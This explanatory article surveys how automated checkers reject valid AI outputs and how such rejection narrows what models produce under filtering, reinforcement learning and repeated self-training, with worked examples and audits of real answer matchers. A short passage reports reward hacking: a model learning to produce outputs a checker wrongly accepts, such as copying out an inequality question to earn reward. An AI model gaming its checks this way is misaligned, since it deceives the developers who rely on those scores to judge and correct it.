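# Valid AI outputs that automated checks reject, and how rejection narrows what AI systems produce

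## What it means for a checker to reject a valid answer

A language model correctly solves a mathematics problem whose answer is 1/2, but writes it as 0.5. A program compares the two answers as text and marks the model's answer wrong because they don't match. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, introduces its subject with this example. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar one, in which a checker marks 12/36 wrong when the expected answer is 1/3.

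Developers run checks like this on a very large scale because they are inexpensive and need no human marker. The Chinese company DeepSeek scored about 5.3 million answers while training one reasoning model, based on the step counts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Developers also use checks to decide which outputs reach a user and which go into the next model's training data. Checks reject some valid outputs. If these are mostly of one kind, that kind can become rarer, because the system discards it or the model learns to stop producing it.

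### Errors, soundness and completeness

The generator is the AI model that produces candidate outputs. The checker is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate (most papers call it a verifier). A false negative is a valid output that the checker rejects, like the 0.5 above. A false positive is an invalid output that it accepts. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four mathematics checkers and found one that accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative difference of one part in ten thousand.

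| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is valid** | Correct acceptance | False negative |
| **Output is invalid** | False positive | Correct rejection |

Researchers express a checker's two error rates as conditional probabilities. Cai and colleagues write ρ₀ for the chance that the checker accepts an invalid output and ρ₁, the false negative rate, for the chance that it rejects a valid one. The false negative rate is easy to confuse with the share of rejected outputs that are valid. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 900 of them valid, and the checker rejects 90 valid answers and all 100 invalid ones. The false negative rate is 10%, but 47% of the rejected answers (90 of 190) are valid. Xin, for example, cites a false negative rate near 38% from Cai and colleagues, but their paper reports that number as the share of rejected answers that were correct.

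A checker is sound if it accepts nothing invalid, and completeness is the corresponding property for valid outputs. Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines completeness to mean that, on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that no prover from the same family of models can get an incorrect solution accepted. Completeness therefore depends only on what one prover writes, while soundness covers anything that any prover in the family might write. For example, a checker that rejects every decimal can be complete for a prover that always writes fractions. A developer can thus satisfy the definition of completeness either by widening what the checker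 accepts or by narrowing what the prover produces.

Whether an output is valid depends on the task. If the answer to a problem is 1/3, 0.333333 is correct when the problem asks for a decimal approximation but wrong when it asks for an exact value. Gupta and Joshi similarly argue that a correct final answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive only if the designer meant to reward sound reasoning.

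### Four kinds of checker

Answer matching is the simplest kind of automated check. The checker finds the final answer in the model's text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a key. An error at any step can cause the checker to reject a correct answer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, documents such failures on its public ranking of language models in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). The old checker expected one fixed closing sentence, so it extracted nothing when a model put a correct answer in a box instead. It also could not convert some unions of intervals, and when comparing answers it treated {1} ∪ {1,4} and {1,4} as different sets.

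For code, the checker runs the program on test inputs. DeepSeek trained on 17,000 competition problems with hidden tests of speed as well as correctness, so a program that computed the right output too slowly would fail. That rejection is a false negative only if the task doesn't ask for efficiency. DeepSeek also had a model write test cases for some problems, then used known-correct programs to remove faulty tests. This guards against false negatives, at least for solutions that behave like those known-correct programs.

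Proof checkers check mathematics written as code. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which a small core program, the kernel, verifies that every step of a proof follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. This makes Lean about as close to sound as checkers get. However, it certifies only the formal statement, which Gupta and Joshi note may not capture the intended problem.

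When no rule or test can check an answer, developers ask another AI model to judge it. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that decides whether a free-form answer matches the expected one. For its later reasoning model, DeepSeek gave a judge the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, with instructions that defined a correct answer as one that "fully aligns with the reference answer in both reasoning process and final conclusion". Read literally, that definition excludes a right answer reached by different reasoning, though a judge may well apply it loosely.

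Checkers differ in how much a rejection proves. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks that test a necessary condition, such as a timetable never putting one teacher in two rooms at once. Failing such a check is evidence that the solution is wrong, but a wrong solution can still pass. A model acting as judge has no comparable protection against rejecting valid work.

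### Where a check acts

A check can act on outputs just before release. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defended an answer while a second, smaller model challenged it. The system reported an answer with confidence only if the second model accepted it and the first model had never revised it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one pair of models gave confident answers to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. Accuracy on the remaining questions was about 30 points lower, so a little over half of those answers were right too. A system that withheld them would lose these correct answers, but the models would keep producing the same mix of answers.

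A check can also determine which data a developer keeps for training. DeepSeek assembled about 600,000 reasoning examples by sampling several responses to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones. It also dropped reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because it was hard to read. Correct solutions with long paragraphs were therefore excluded along with wrong ones, and the next model trained on what remained.

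The check has its most direct influence as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model earns a fixed reward if the checker confirms its answer and nothing otherwise. In the version that DeepSeek popularised, one round goes as follows:

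1. The model writes several answers to the same question (DeepSeek used 16).
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become likelier and answers with a negative one become less likely.

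Suppose that eight of the 16 answers are correct, four written as fractions and four as decimals, and that the checker accepts only the fractions. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each fraction gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every other answer gets about −0.58. With a perfect checker, all eight correct answers would get +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update therefore penalizes each correct decimal as much as each wrong answer, and rewards each fraction more than it would with a perfect checker. If the checker rejects all 16 answers, every reward equals the average and the question provides no learning signal.

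Some outputs are never scored. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of this training because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

### Random and systematic error

Decimals are at a disadvantage in that example because the checker's mistakes follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random when its chance depends only on whether the output is valid. A checker that rejects a random fifth of valid answers makes random errors. A systematic error depends on some feature of the problem or the output, such as its format, language or difficulty.

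A model can learn to avoid a checker's systematic errors by no longer writing what the checker rejects. The false negative rate can then fall even if the checker hasn't improved, whereas under random error, which the model can't avoid, the rate stays constant throughout training. A low false negative rate late in training can therefore occur even if the model has completely stopped producing some kind of valid answer. Much of the mathematical work still assumes constant rates, including that of Cai and colleagues, who acknowledge that errors in deployed systems can depend on content.

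### Correct, certifiable, legible, conventional

A checker can accept an output that is flawed in some respects and reject one that is good. At least four properties need to be distinguished. An output may be correct, and may also be certifiable (the checker at hand can confirm it), legible (a person can tell by reading whether it is right), or conventional (it resembles what people usually write).

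Lean cannot accept a proof as printed in a mathematics textbook, even though such proofs are typically correct, readable and conventional. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that translating a single page can take days or weeks, even when the computer already has all the concepts.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is the reverse case. It is correct and certifiable, but it was not legible when it appeared. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it in November 2026 after about six weeks of work with the company's model, Claude. The Lean community certified the proof, some 17 million lines of Lean, the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge did not yet understand all of its arguments. Daniel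 Litt of the University of Toronto said that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

An output can be unconventional and still be correct, legible and accepted by the checker. An early version of DeepSeek's model sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. An answer matcher accepts such a solution if the final answer is right, and a bilingual reader can follow it. DeepSeek still added a reward for staying in one language, and reported that this slightly reduced performance. An output can also be legible and conventional but incorrect, such as a neatly set out solution with an arithmetic mistake.

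### Refuted and unconfirmed

A rejection can mean that the checker found the output to be wrong, or that it could not parse the output or confirm it within its limits on time or steps. When Lean rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true, and a few more lines might repair the argument.

Most systems give an answer they could not check the same score as a wrong answer. The mathematics checker for reinforcement learning documented in *MathRubric* has a default limit of five seconds per answer. It gives 0.0 to answers that time out, answers it cannot parse, and wrong answers. The protocol of Sedoc and colleagues counts an exchange that runs out of rounds without a verdict as a rejection.

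Xin counted wrong verdicts separately from missing ones. One of the four checkers returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the correct answers it received, but every verdict it returned was right. Counting the missing verdicts as errors would suggest that it misjudges about one correct answer in eight. A better parser or a longer time limit can fix a missing verdict, but fixing a wrong one requires a better rule. Time limits also cause unintended systematic error, because they reject the answers that take longest to check.

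### Why designers accept false negatives

Designers mostly tolerate false negatives because a wrong acceptance usually costs more. Consider a system that draws answers until one passes, and let p be the chance that any one answer is valid. The answer that passes is valid with probability

p(1 − ρ₁) / [p(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − p)ρ₀].

If the checker is sound, ρ₀ is zero and every answer that passes is valid, however many valid answers the checker rejects. With p at 0.2, rejecting half of the valid answers only raises the average number of draws from five to ten. If the checker instead accepts every valid answer and one in ten invalid answers, only 71% of the answers that pass are valid, and further draws do not raise that share. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work on program tests that also found that false positives limit this kind of resampling, however much computing power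 is used.

During training, a model can also learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek gave this risk as a reason for using fixed rules instead of learned reward models on reasoning tasks. Math-Verify, the matcher that Hugging Face adopted for its ranking, is deliberately designed to reject one kind of valid answer. According to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, if the key is the interval (1, 2), the program by default rejects the equivalent inequality 1 < x < 2. Otherwise, a model asked to solve an inequality could earn the reward by copying out the question.

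The case for tolerance is sound within limits, but its calculation assumes that valid answers are interchangeable and that each new draw has the same chance of passing. Both assumptions can fail when the checker's errors are systematic. If the checker rejects every form of valid answer that a model can give to a problem, no number of draws will get a valid answer accepted. If it rejects only one form among several, the system still delivers correct answers but never in that form, so variety falls while accuracy stays the same. Variety can also shrink under a checker that makes no mistakes, since reinforcement learning may concentrate a model on a few of the answers that earn the reward. The remaining question is when rejections only waste good answers and when they change what the system produces.

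## Theory: how selective rejection changes what a system produces

A checker that rejects some kinds of valid answer more often than others changes the mix of valid answers it accepts, and a system that trains on its own accepted outputs repeats that change in every round of training. If the checker rejected every kind equally often, some good answers would be lost but the mix would stay the same.

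### The selection formula

Suppose a generator produces output y with probability p(y), and the checker accepts y with probability a(y). The outputs that the system keeps then follow the distribution

p(y)a(y) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(y)a(y) over all outputs, or the overall share that the checker accepts.

If a(y) is the same for every valid output, the check doesn't change their relative proportions. For example, a checker that rejects a random fifth of valid answers leaves four fifths of each kind. If a(y) differs between two kinds, A and B, the check multiplies the odds of A to B by a(A)/a(B). Only this ratio matters, so a checker that accepts 10% of A and 5% of B shifts the mix as much as one that accepts all of A and half of B.

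If a developer trains the next model to reproduce exactly what the system kept, and runs the same checker on it, the odds change by the same factor again. After n rounds, they have changed by that factor to the power n. For example, suppose all of a model's answers are correct, 70% of them conventional and 30% unconventional, and the checker accepts 95% of the conventional answers and 50% of the unconventional ones. Of every 100 answers, an average of 66.5 conventional and 15 unconventional ones pass in the first round, so the unconventional share falls to 18.4%.

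| Rounds completed | Unconventional share of answers | False negative rate at the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 18.5% |
| 1 | 18.4% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 5.8% |

The false negative rate falls by more than two thirds although the checker never changes, and accuracy stays at 100%. If the checker had instead rejected a random 18.5% of valid answers, the unconventional share would still be 30%.

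Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derive the same rule for a widely used kind of self-training. A model writes many solutions, a checker scores each 1 or 0, and the developer fine-tunes on those that score 1. The training distribution is then proportional to the score times the model's own probability of writing the solution, and whether the solution is actually correct is not a factor in this product. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) argues that the training signal in a self-training loop depends only on the verifier, so the loop removes the errors the verifier can detect and keeps the rest as false positives. By the same reasoning, it also removes valid answers that the verifier cannot recognise. In the system the paper analyses, a stronger "teacher" model replaces each rejected output, so when the verifier rejects a correct answer, a user would receive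 the teacher's version instead.

### One reinforcement learning update

A filter leaves rejected answers out of the training data, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the model away from them, as it did with the decimals in the earlier example. Even a single rejection has this effect. If the check accepts three correct answers out of eight and rejects one correct answer and four wrong ones, each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.29, and the rejected correct answer gets the same −0.77 as the wrong ones.

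When the checker accepts a kind of correct answer only some of the time, training can reinforce or discourage it, depending on how often the model is right. In a large group, the average advantage of that kind of answer is the difference between its acceptance rate and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With the two kinds of answer from the example above, in the same 70:30 mix, and a checker that rejects every wrong answer, the average reward is 0.33 when the model is right 40% of the time. Unconventional correct answers then get an average advantage of +0.37 and conventional ones get +1.33, so training reinforces both. When the model is right 90% of the time, the average reward rises to 0.73. Conventional correct answers still get +0.49, but unconventional ones get −0.53, so training discourages them.

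Training encourages unconventional answers while the average reward is below 0.5, the rate at which the checker accepts them, and suppresses them once the average rises above 0.5. The effect can therefore reverse during training with no change in the checker, and a short experiment could miss the later suppression.

### Random errors and the index J

When errors are random, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − ρ₁ and a wrong one earns ρ₀, where ρ₁ is the false negative rate and ρ₀ the false positive rate. The difference is

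J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁,

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more readily than correct ones. Subtracting the group average removes the constant ρ₀ and leaves a learning signal that random errors have shrunk by the factor J. As Gupta and Joshi note, the factor is exactly J only if training stops at that subtraction, because dividing by the standard deviation changes it again.

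Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, include that division and work out what happens over a whole training run. They treat each problem as a choice among a few recurring types of solution, some correct and some wrong. Let b be the model's total probability of choosing a wrong type, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, with one type of each, b changes at the rate

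−η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)².

Every factor except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. They estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, using 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test verdicts at random. The model began with 12.8% accuracy on 594 separate problems. After 1,410 steps, it reached 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1, it fell to 0.16%. These results support the predicted change of direction at J = 0. The runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about that.

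Their own equations also imply that random false negatives do more than lengthen training by a constant factor. Once the model is nearly always right, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/t if there are false negatives and 1/t² if there are none, where t is the number of steps. Ten times as many steps then cut the error tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The difference comes from dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Without false negatives, a nearly perfect model's rewards hardly vary, so dividing by the small σ magnifies the remaining signal. Random rejections keep the rewards varying, which removes this boost. With a fixed training budget, the slower progress leaves the model less accurate.

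Early in training the comparison can go the other way. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their late-stage result, but that result favours training without false negatives. The better explanation is again σ. For a model that is right 12.8% of the time, σ is about 0.19 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.44 when all are false positives, so the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is more than twice as large in the first case.

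J averages over all answers, so it can hide systematic errors. Suppose a checker accepts every conventional correct answer but rejects every unconventional one and every wrong answer, and correct answers are again 70% conventional and 30% unconventional. J is 0.7, and accuracy can still climb to 100% because the model can always answer conventionally. But unconventional correct answers get the same reward as wrong ones, so training eliminates both. If the checker also accepted some wrong answers, unconventional correct answers would get less reward on average than wrong ones.

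*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested Rad and colleagues' prediction on real program tests that accept some faulty code, and found a similar problem with averages. J was positive and, as predicted, the share of false positives did not grow. But close to half of the reward that the tests wrongly gave went to real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks that an analyst could have identified in advance from the code.

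Accepting every type of correct solution at the same rate preserves variety under exact refitting, but not under reinforcement learning. In Rad and colleagues' model, the type of correct solution with the largest initial share eventually displaces the others, even when the checker makes no errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports this kind of narrowing with checkers that decide correctness exactly. Random checker errors also slow this process, but they don't change which type becomes dominant.

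### What resampling can repair

Drawing more answers makes up for rejections only if each new draw has a fresh chance of acceptance.

Suppose a model draws 16 answers per problem, each with a 20% chance of being correct. If the checker has no false negatives, at least one correct answer passes with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. If the checker rejects a random 40% of correct answers, each draw has a 12% chance of being correct and accepted, and at least one correct answer passes 87% of the time. Raising the number of draws from 16 to 28 restores the 97%. If the checker instead rejects every correct answer on 40% of the problems and none on the rest, the average false negative rate is the same, but a correct answer passes on only 58% of problems, and no number of draws can raise this above 60%.

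| | 16 draws | 64 draws | Unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false negatives | 97% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Random 40% of correct answers rejected | 87% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| All correct answers rejected on 40% of problems | 58% | 60% | 60% |

Less extreme cases fall in between. The chance that a correct answer survives rises with the acceptance rate, but by less and less, so gains on easily checked problems don't make up for losses on the others. If problems are equally hard and the average false negative rate is fixed, variation in that rate between problems therefore always lowers the number solved. There is evidence that checker failures cluster by problem in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight answers to the same question, though shared difficulty may explain part of it.

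When a checker rejects correct answers because of their form, regardless of the problem, it reduces accuracy no more than random errors would. If 40% of the correct answers to every problem are decimals and the checker rejects all decimals, at least one correct answer still passes 87% of the time, but none of the answers that pass are decimals.

Drawing more samples doesn't help against false positives, the wrong outputs that a check accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that the best number of attempts was often below ten after accounting for the harm from false positives.

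Dorner and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-N-Reroll* that accuracy on each problem depends on the checker's ROC curve, which plots the share of valid answers accepted against the share of invalid answers accepted as the acceptance threshold varies. Gupta and Joshi add that the accuracy attainable with unlimited draws depends on the part of the curve where the checker accepts almost no invalid answers. A developer with plenty of computing power can therefore gain accuracy by setting a threshold so strict that it rejects many valid answers.

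### Why some rejection is unavoidable

A better parser would stop a checker from rejecting 0.5 when the answer key is 1/2, but checks on what programs do can't be made perfect. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, such as returning twice its input for every whole number. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can always finish and give the right answer for every program.

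The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker for doubling existed. Take any program P and any input w, and write a new program Q that works as follows:

1. Q runs P on w and discards the result.
2. Q then returns twice its own input.

Q is a correct doubling program if P stops on w, and otherwise Q never returns anything. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore show whether P stops on w, but Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case. The same construction works for other properties of a program's behaviour.

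A checker that always halts and is sound, meaning it accepts no invalid programs, must therefore reject some valid ones. Its designer can add any particular valid program to the accepted list, but no finite number of additions will cover them all.

The theorem doesn't establish how many programs a checker rejects, or which ones. The unavoidable errors might all involve contrived programs that no model would write. A checker could also accept every valid program from a single prover, if that prover writes only programs that are easy to check.

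Program tests avoid the limit set by the theorem because they check only chosen inputs and set a time limit. For example, a computer can always determine whether a program gives the right output on each of 50 inputs within two seconds. But a program that passes may still fail on an input that wasn't tested.

In an ordinary formal system, by contrast, a checker with enough time and memory will always judge a finished proof correctly, since it only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what programs do when they run, and a proof's correctness depends only on its text.

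A developer can require each program to come with a certificate, meaning material that lets a checker confirm the output, in this case a formal proof that the program does its job. The checker then never rejects a valid certificate, but the system still rejects valid programs that come without one. For any sound formal system, some correct programs have no proof of correctness within it, and for others the shortest proof may be too long for any generator to find. The false negatives now occur because the generator fails to supply a proof, rather than because the checker makes an error, so programs that are hard to prove correct are at a disadvantage.

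### Repeated training on checked data

The 70:30 example assumed one checker and a few rounds. Two lines of theory deal with what happens if the rounds continue.

Image generators such as Midjourney offer a user four pictures and let the user enlarge a favourite. The enlarged pictures end up in datasets on which developers train later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model this kind of selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A user sees K candidates and picks one, each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r scores how much people like it. As K grows, the new probability of an output approaches its old probability multiplied by e^r and divided by the average of e^r. This is the selection formula with e^r in place of a(y). Selection is weaker when K is small, because one round can multiply an output's probability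 by at most K.

If the model trains only on these choices, it converges to producing only the highest-scoring outputs, in their original proportions. Applied to checkers, this means that the original mix of valid answers lasts indefinitely if the checker accepts every kind equally often. If it accepts one kind even slightly more often, that kind eventually displaces the others, though this can take a long time. For example, when two kinds start out equally common and the checker accepts 95% of the first and 94% of the second, the second still makes up about 26% of answers after 100 rounds.

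An experiment by Ferbach and colleagues shows that selection can make a category rarer even when the criterion doesn't refer to it. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 based on a separate image classifier's confidence, regardless of which class it assigned. Over repeated rounds, the ten classes became increasingly unequal in size because the classifier was more confident about some of them. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average confidence still rose.

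This steadying effect follows from the selection formula. If half of each round's training data in the 70:30 example comes from the original mix, the unconventional share settles at about 21% instead of falling towards zero. Original data that have already passed through the same checker offer less protection, because they contain fewer of the answers it rejects.

In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extend the theory to people who differ in taste and choose inconsistently. The loop still converges, but without reference data its endpoint is unstable, because a small change in the scores can alter which outputs score highest, and the loop then converges entirely on those. They prove that the endpoint is stable when reference data make up more than 1 − 1/K of the total, where K is the number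 of candidates, or 75% with four candidates. A bound by Ferbach and colleagues on how far the model can drift has the same threshold. This threshold is probably stricter than necessary. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, which kept one image in 20, it would be 95%, but two thirds was enough.

However, reference data may not be enough when outputs are selected deliberately to mislead the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), which also used CIFAR-10, found that a limited amount of real data failed to offset this kind of selection.

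Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a checker that accepts or rejects each item, a setup closer to the systems discussed here. Their model is a linear regression, in which an outcome equals a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise, and the task is to estimate the true weights θ*. The checker uses its own estimate of the weights, θc, which the paper calls its knowledge center, and accepts a data point if the outcome is close enough to what θc predicts. Each round, the current model generates data, the checker filters them and the developer fits a new model to what remains.

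One round of this can improve or worsen the estimate. Discarding outlying points makes the estimate less noisy but also pulls it towards θc. If θc is near the truth and there were few original data points, the reduction in noise outweighs the pull, and the new model is better than one fitted to the real data alone. Over many rounds, the estimate converges to θc wherever it started, as long as the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter checker only speeds up the convergence. A slightly biased checker can therefore produce early gains that later level off or reverse. In a 60-round simulation, the estimate settled at the checker's weights instead of the true ones.

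Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. A second network judged how real each image looked, and only the top 10% for each digit went into the next round. The researchers selected images separately for each digit because the easy digits would otherwise have dominated. Image quality improved greatly, then levelled off below that of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The researchers attribute this limit partly to the small starting set and partly to the second network, which disproportionately rejected the kinds of image that were harder to generate.

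In a third test, on news summaries, results also improved and then levelled off. This test offers little evidence about variety, because the model always wrote its most likely summary and the checker compared each one with a human reference.

The two theories reach different endpoints because they assume different generators. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, training only reweights outputs that the model could already produce, so the endpoint depends on both the checker and the starting model. In Yi and colleagues' theory, training adjusts weights that can take any value, and the starting model eventually has no effect on the endpoint. Language models trained with RLVR are closer to the first case, at least in Rad and colleagues' analysis, where training can't create a type of solution that begins with zero probability. If selection has completely removed a type of answer, repairing the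 checker would not by itself bring it back.

### Assumptions that real systems break

The percentages in the worked example depend on exact refitting. Singh and colleagues' method follows the formula most closely, but it restarts every round from the original pretrained model, which limits drift, and uses at most ten accepted solutions per problem so that easy problems don't dominate. They also stopped after a few rounds, since mathematics scores improved little after the first round and programming scores fell in the second. Three rounds would still cut the unconventional share from 30% to 6% under exact refitting. In their experiments, though, the trained model did better than the original on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, at every k they tried, so any loss of variety did not make it fail on more problems.

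The formula describes averages, but in a small sample a rare kind of answer can disappear by chance before selection removes it. If 10.6% of accepted solutions are unconventional and the developer keeps ten for a problem, the chance that all ten are conventional is about one in three. Rad and colleagues compare this effect to genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in small populations.

Many developers also penalise a model for moving away from its starting distribution, as measured by the KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two distributions. The penalty stops selection before it is complete. If a model maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence, its best distribution is the starting one multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled. In the 70:30 example, the unconventional share would settle at about 21% with β at 1 and about 0.5% with β at 0.1. Rad and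 colleagues set β to zero in their experiment, which removed the penalty.

The theories based on reweighting outputs also treat each kind of answer as separate, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. This could make the loss of variety larger or smaller than predicted. A model that loses reward for decimals on one set of problems may stop writing them on others, where the checker would have accepted them. It may also learn to keep the same reasoning and convert its decimals to fractions, which changes only the notation. Egashira and colleagues describe a model avoiding a rejected format in this way. An unconventional method is harder to convert because the checker fails to recognise the method itself.

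Most of this work assumes that the checker's error rates are constant. Cai and colleagues also require that, among correct answers and among incorrect ones, the checker's mistakes don't depend on what the model wrote. Rejection that depends on format violates both assumptions. Gupta and Joshi also find that checkers' errors change as the generator improves, so an acceptance rate measured before training may not hold by the end of it.

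## Audits: which correct answers real checkers reject

To find a checker's false negatives, an auditor needs a more reliable way to decide which outputs are valid. Some auditors have stronger models or human experts regrade the outputs. Others construct answers that must be correct, so every rejection is an error.

### Answer matchers and real model outputs

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited a small reasoning model's answers to Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and Prime Verifier, a widely used matcher that recognises many equivalent expressions, marked the answers. It rejected about 226,000 that were in the required format. Two other language models compared these with the answer key, and the researchers counted a false negative only when both judged the answer correct.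 By this test, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were false negatives. In a hand check of 200 of these, only one was wrong.

This figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all the model's responses, as the paper's abstract says. The false negative rate is much lower. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so the matcher accepted at most 774,000. If all of those were valid, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 valid answers, or about 10%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since some of the 774,000 were wrong or in the wrong format. The hand check also couldn't reveal valid answers that one of the two models had missed.

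The errors were unevenly spread across problem sources. In CN_K12, more than half of the rejected answers were correct. The most common cause was natural language in the model's answer or in the answer key, which a matcher built for mathematical expressions handles badly. The next most common was formatting, such as missing spaces, followed by notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. A language model assigned these causes, so their order is more reliable than any exact shares would be.

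### What changed when the rejected answers counted

Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two base models, with eight answers per question. Early in one run, Prime Verifier rejected all eight answers to about half of the questions. According to the stronger models, all eight were wrong for only 35% of the questions. So 15% of the questions gave no learning signal even though the model had answered them correctly at least once.

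To fix this, the researchers trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck every answer that Prime Verifier rejected. They compared training with and without TinyV on 5,000 questions that had produced false negatives. They tested the resulting models on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to match, and on three standard mathematics tests.

| Base model | Test | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV |
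|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of three standard tests | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of three standard tests | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Nearly all the benefit was on the kind of question that the matcher marks badly. A language model marked HardVerify-Math and could accept any equivalent form, so the gain there probably isn't just a change of notation. But it could be partly an artefact, because TinyV was trained on language models' verdicts and might accept some of the same wrong answers. The standard tests are biased the other way, because Prime Verifier marked them and gave no credit for correct answers in forms it rejects.

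Developers sometimes avoid the problem by training only on questions with simple answers. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 questions from another collection, DeepScaleR. The two models trained on them scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, lower than models trained on the harder-to-check questions with the faulty matcher. The comparison is loose, because the harder-to-check questions came from Big-Math, which also supplied half of HardVerify-Math. Still, it suggests that leaving out questions a checker handles badly also hurts performance.

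These results measure lost correct answers, not variety, because each trained model gave only its most likely answer to each test question.

### Answer matchers and constructed answers

Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction in unreduced form. If a checker rejects a rewritten answer, the checker is certainly wrong, so the audit didn't need a second marker.

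The four checkers were a text normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics work, two settings of Math-Verify, and a cascade that tries exact text, then numerical closeness, then algebra. Math-Verify's default setting reads LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics, and the other reads plain expressions. Xin reports that the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the variants. Each checker was tested only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, so the inputs weren't quite the same, although Xin calls them "identical".

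For every checker, at least half of the variants differed from the reference only in whitespace or punctuation. The last column below gives the rates recalculated from Xin's counts without those variants.

| Checker | Variants tested | Accepted | Accepted, leaving out whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | about 95% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | about 79% |
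| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | about 97% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | about 62% |

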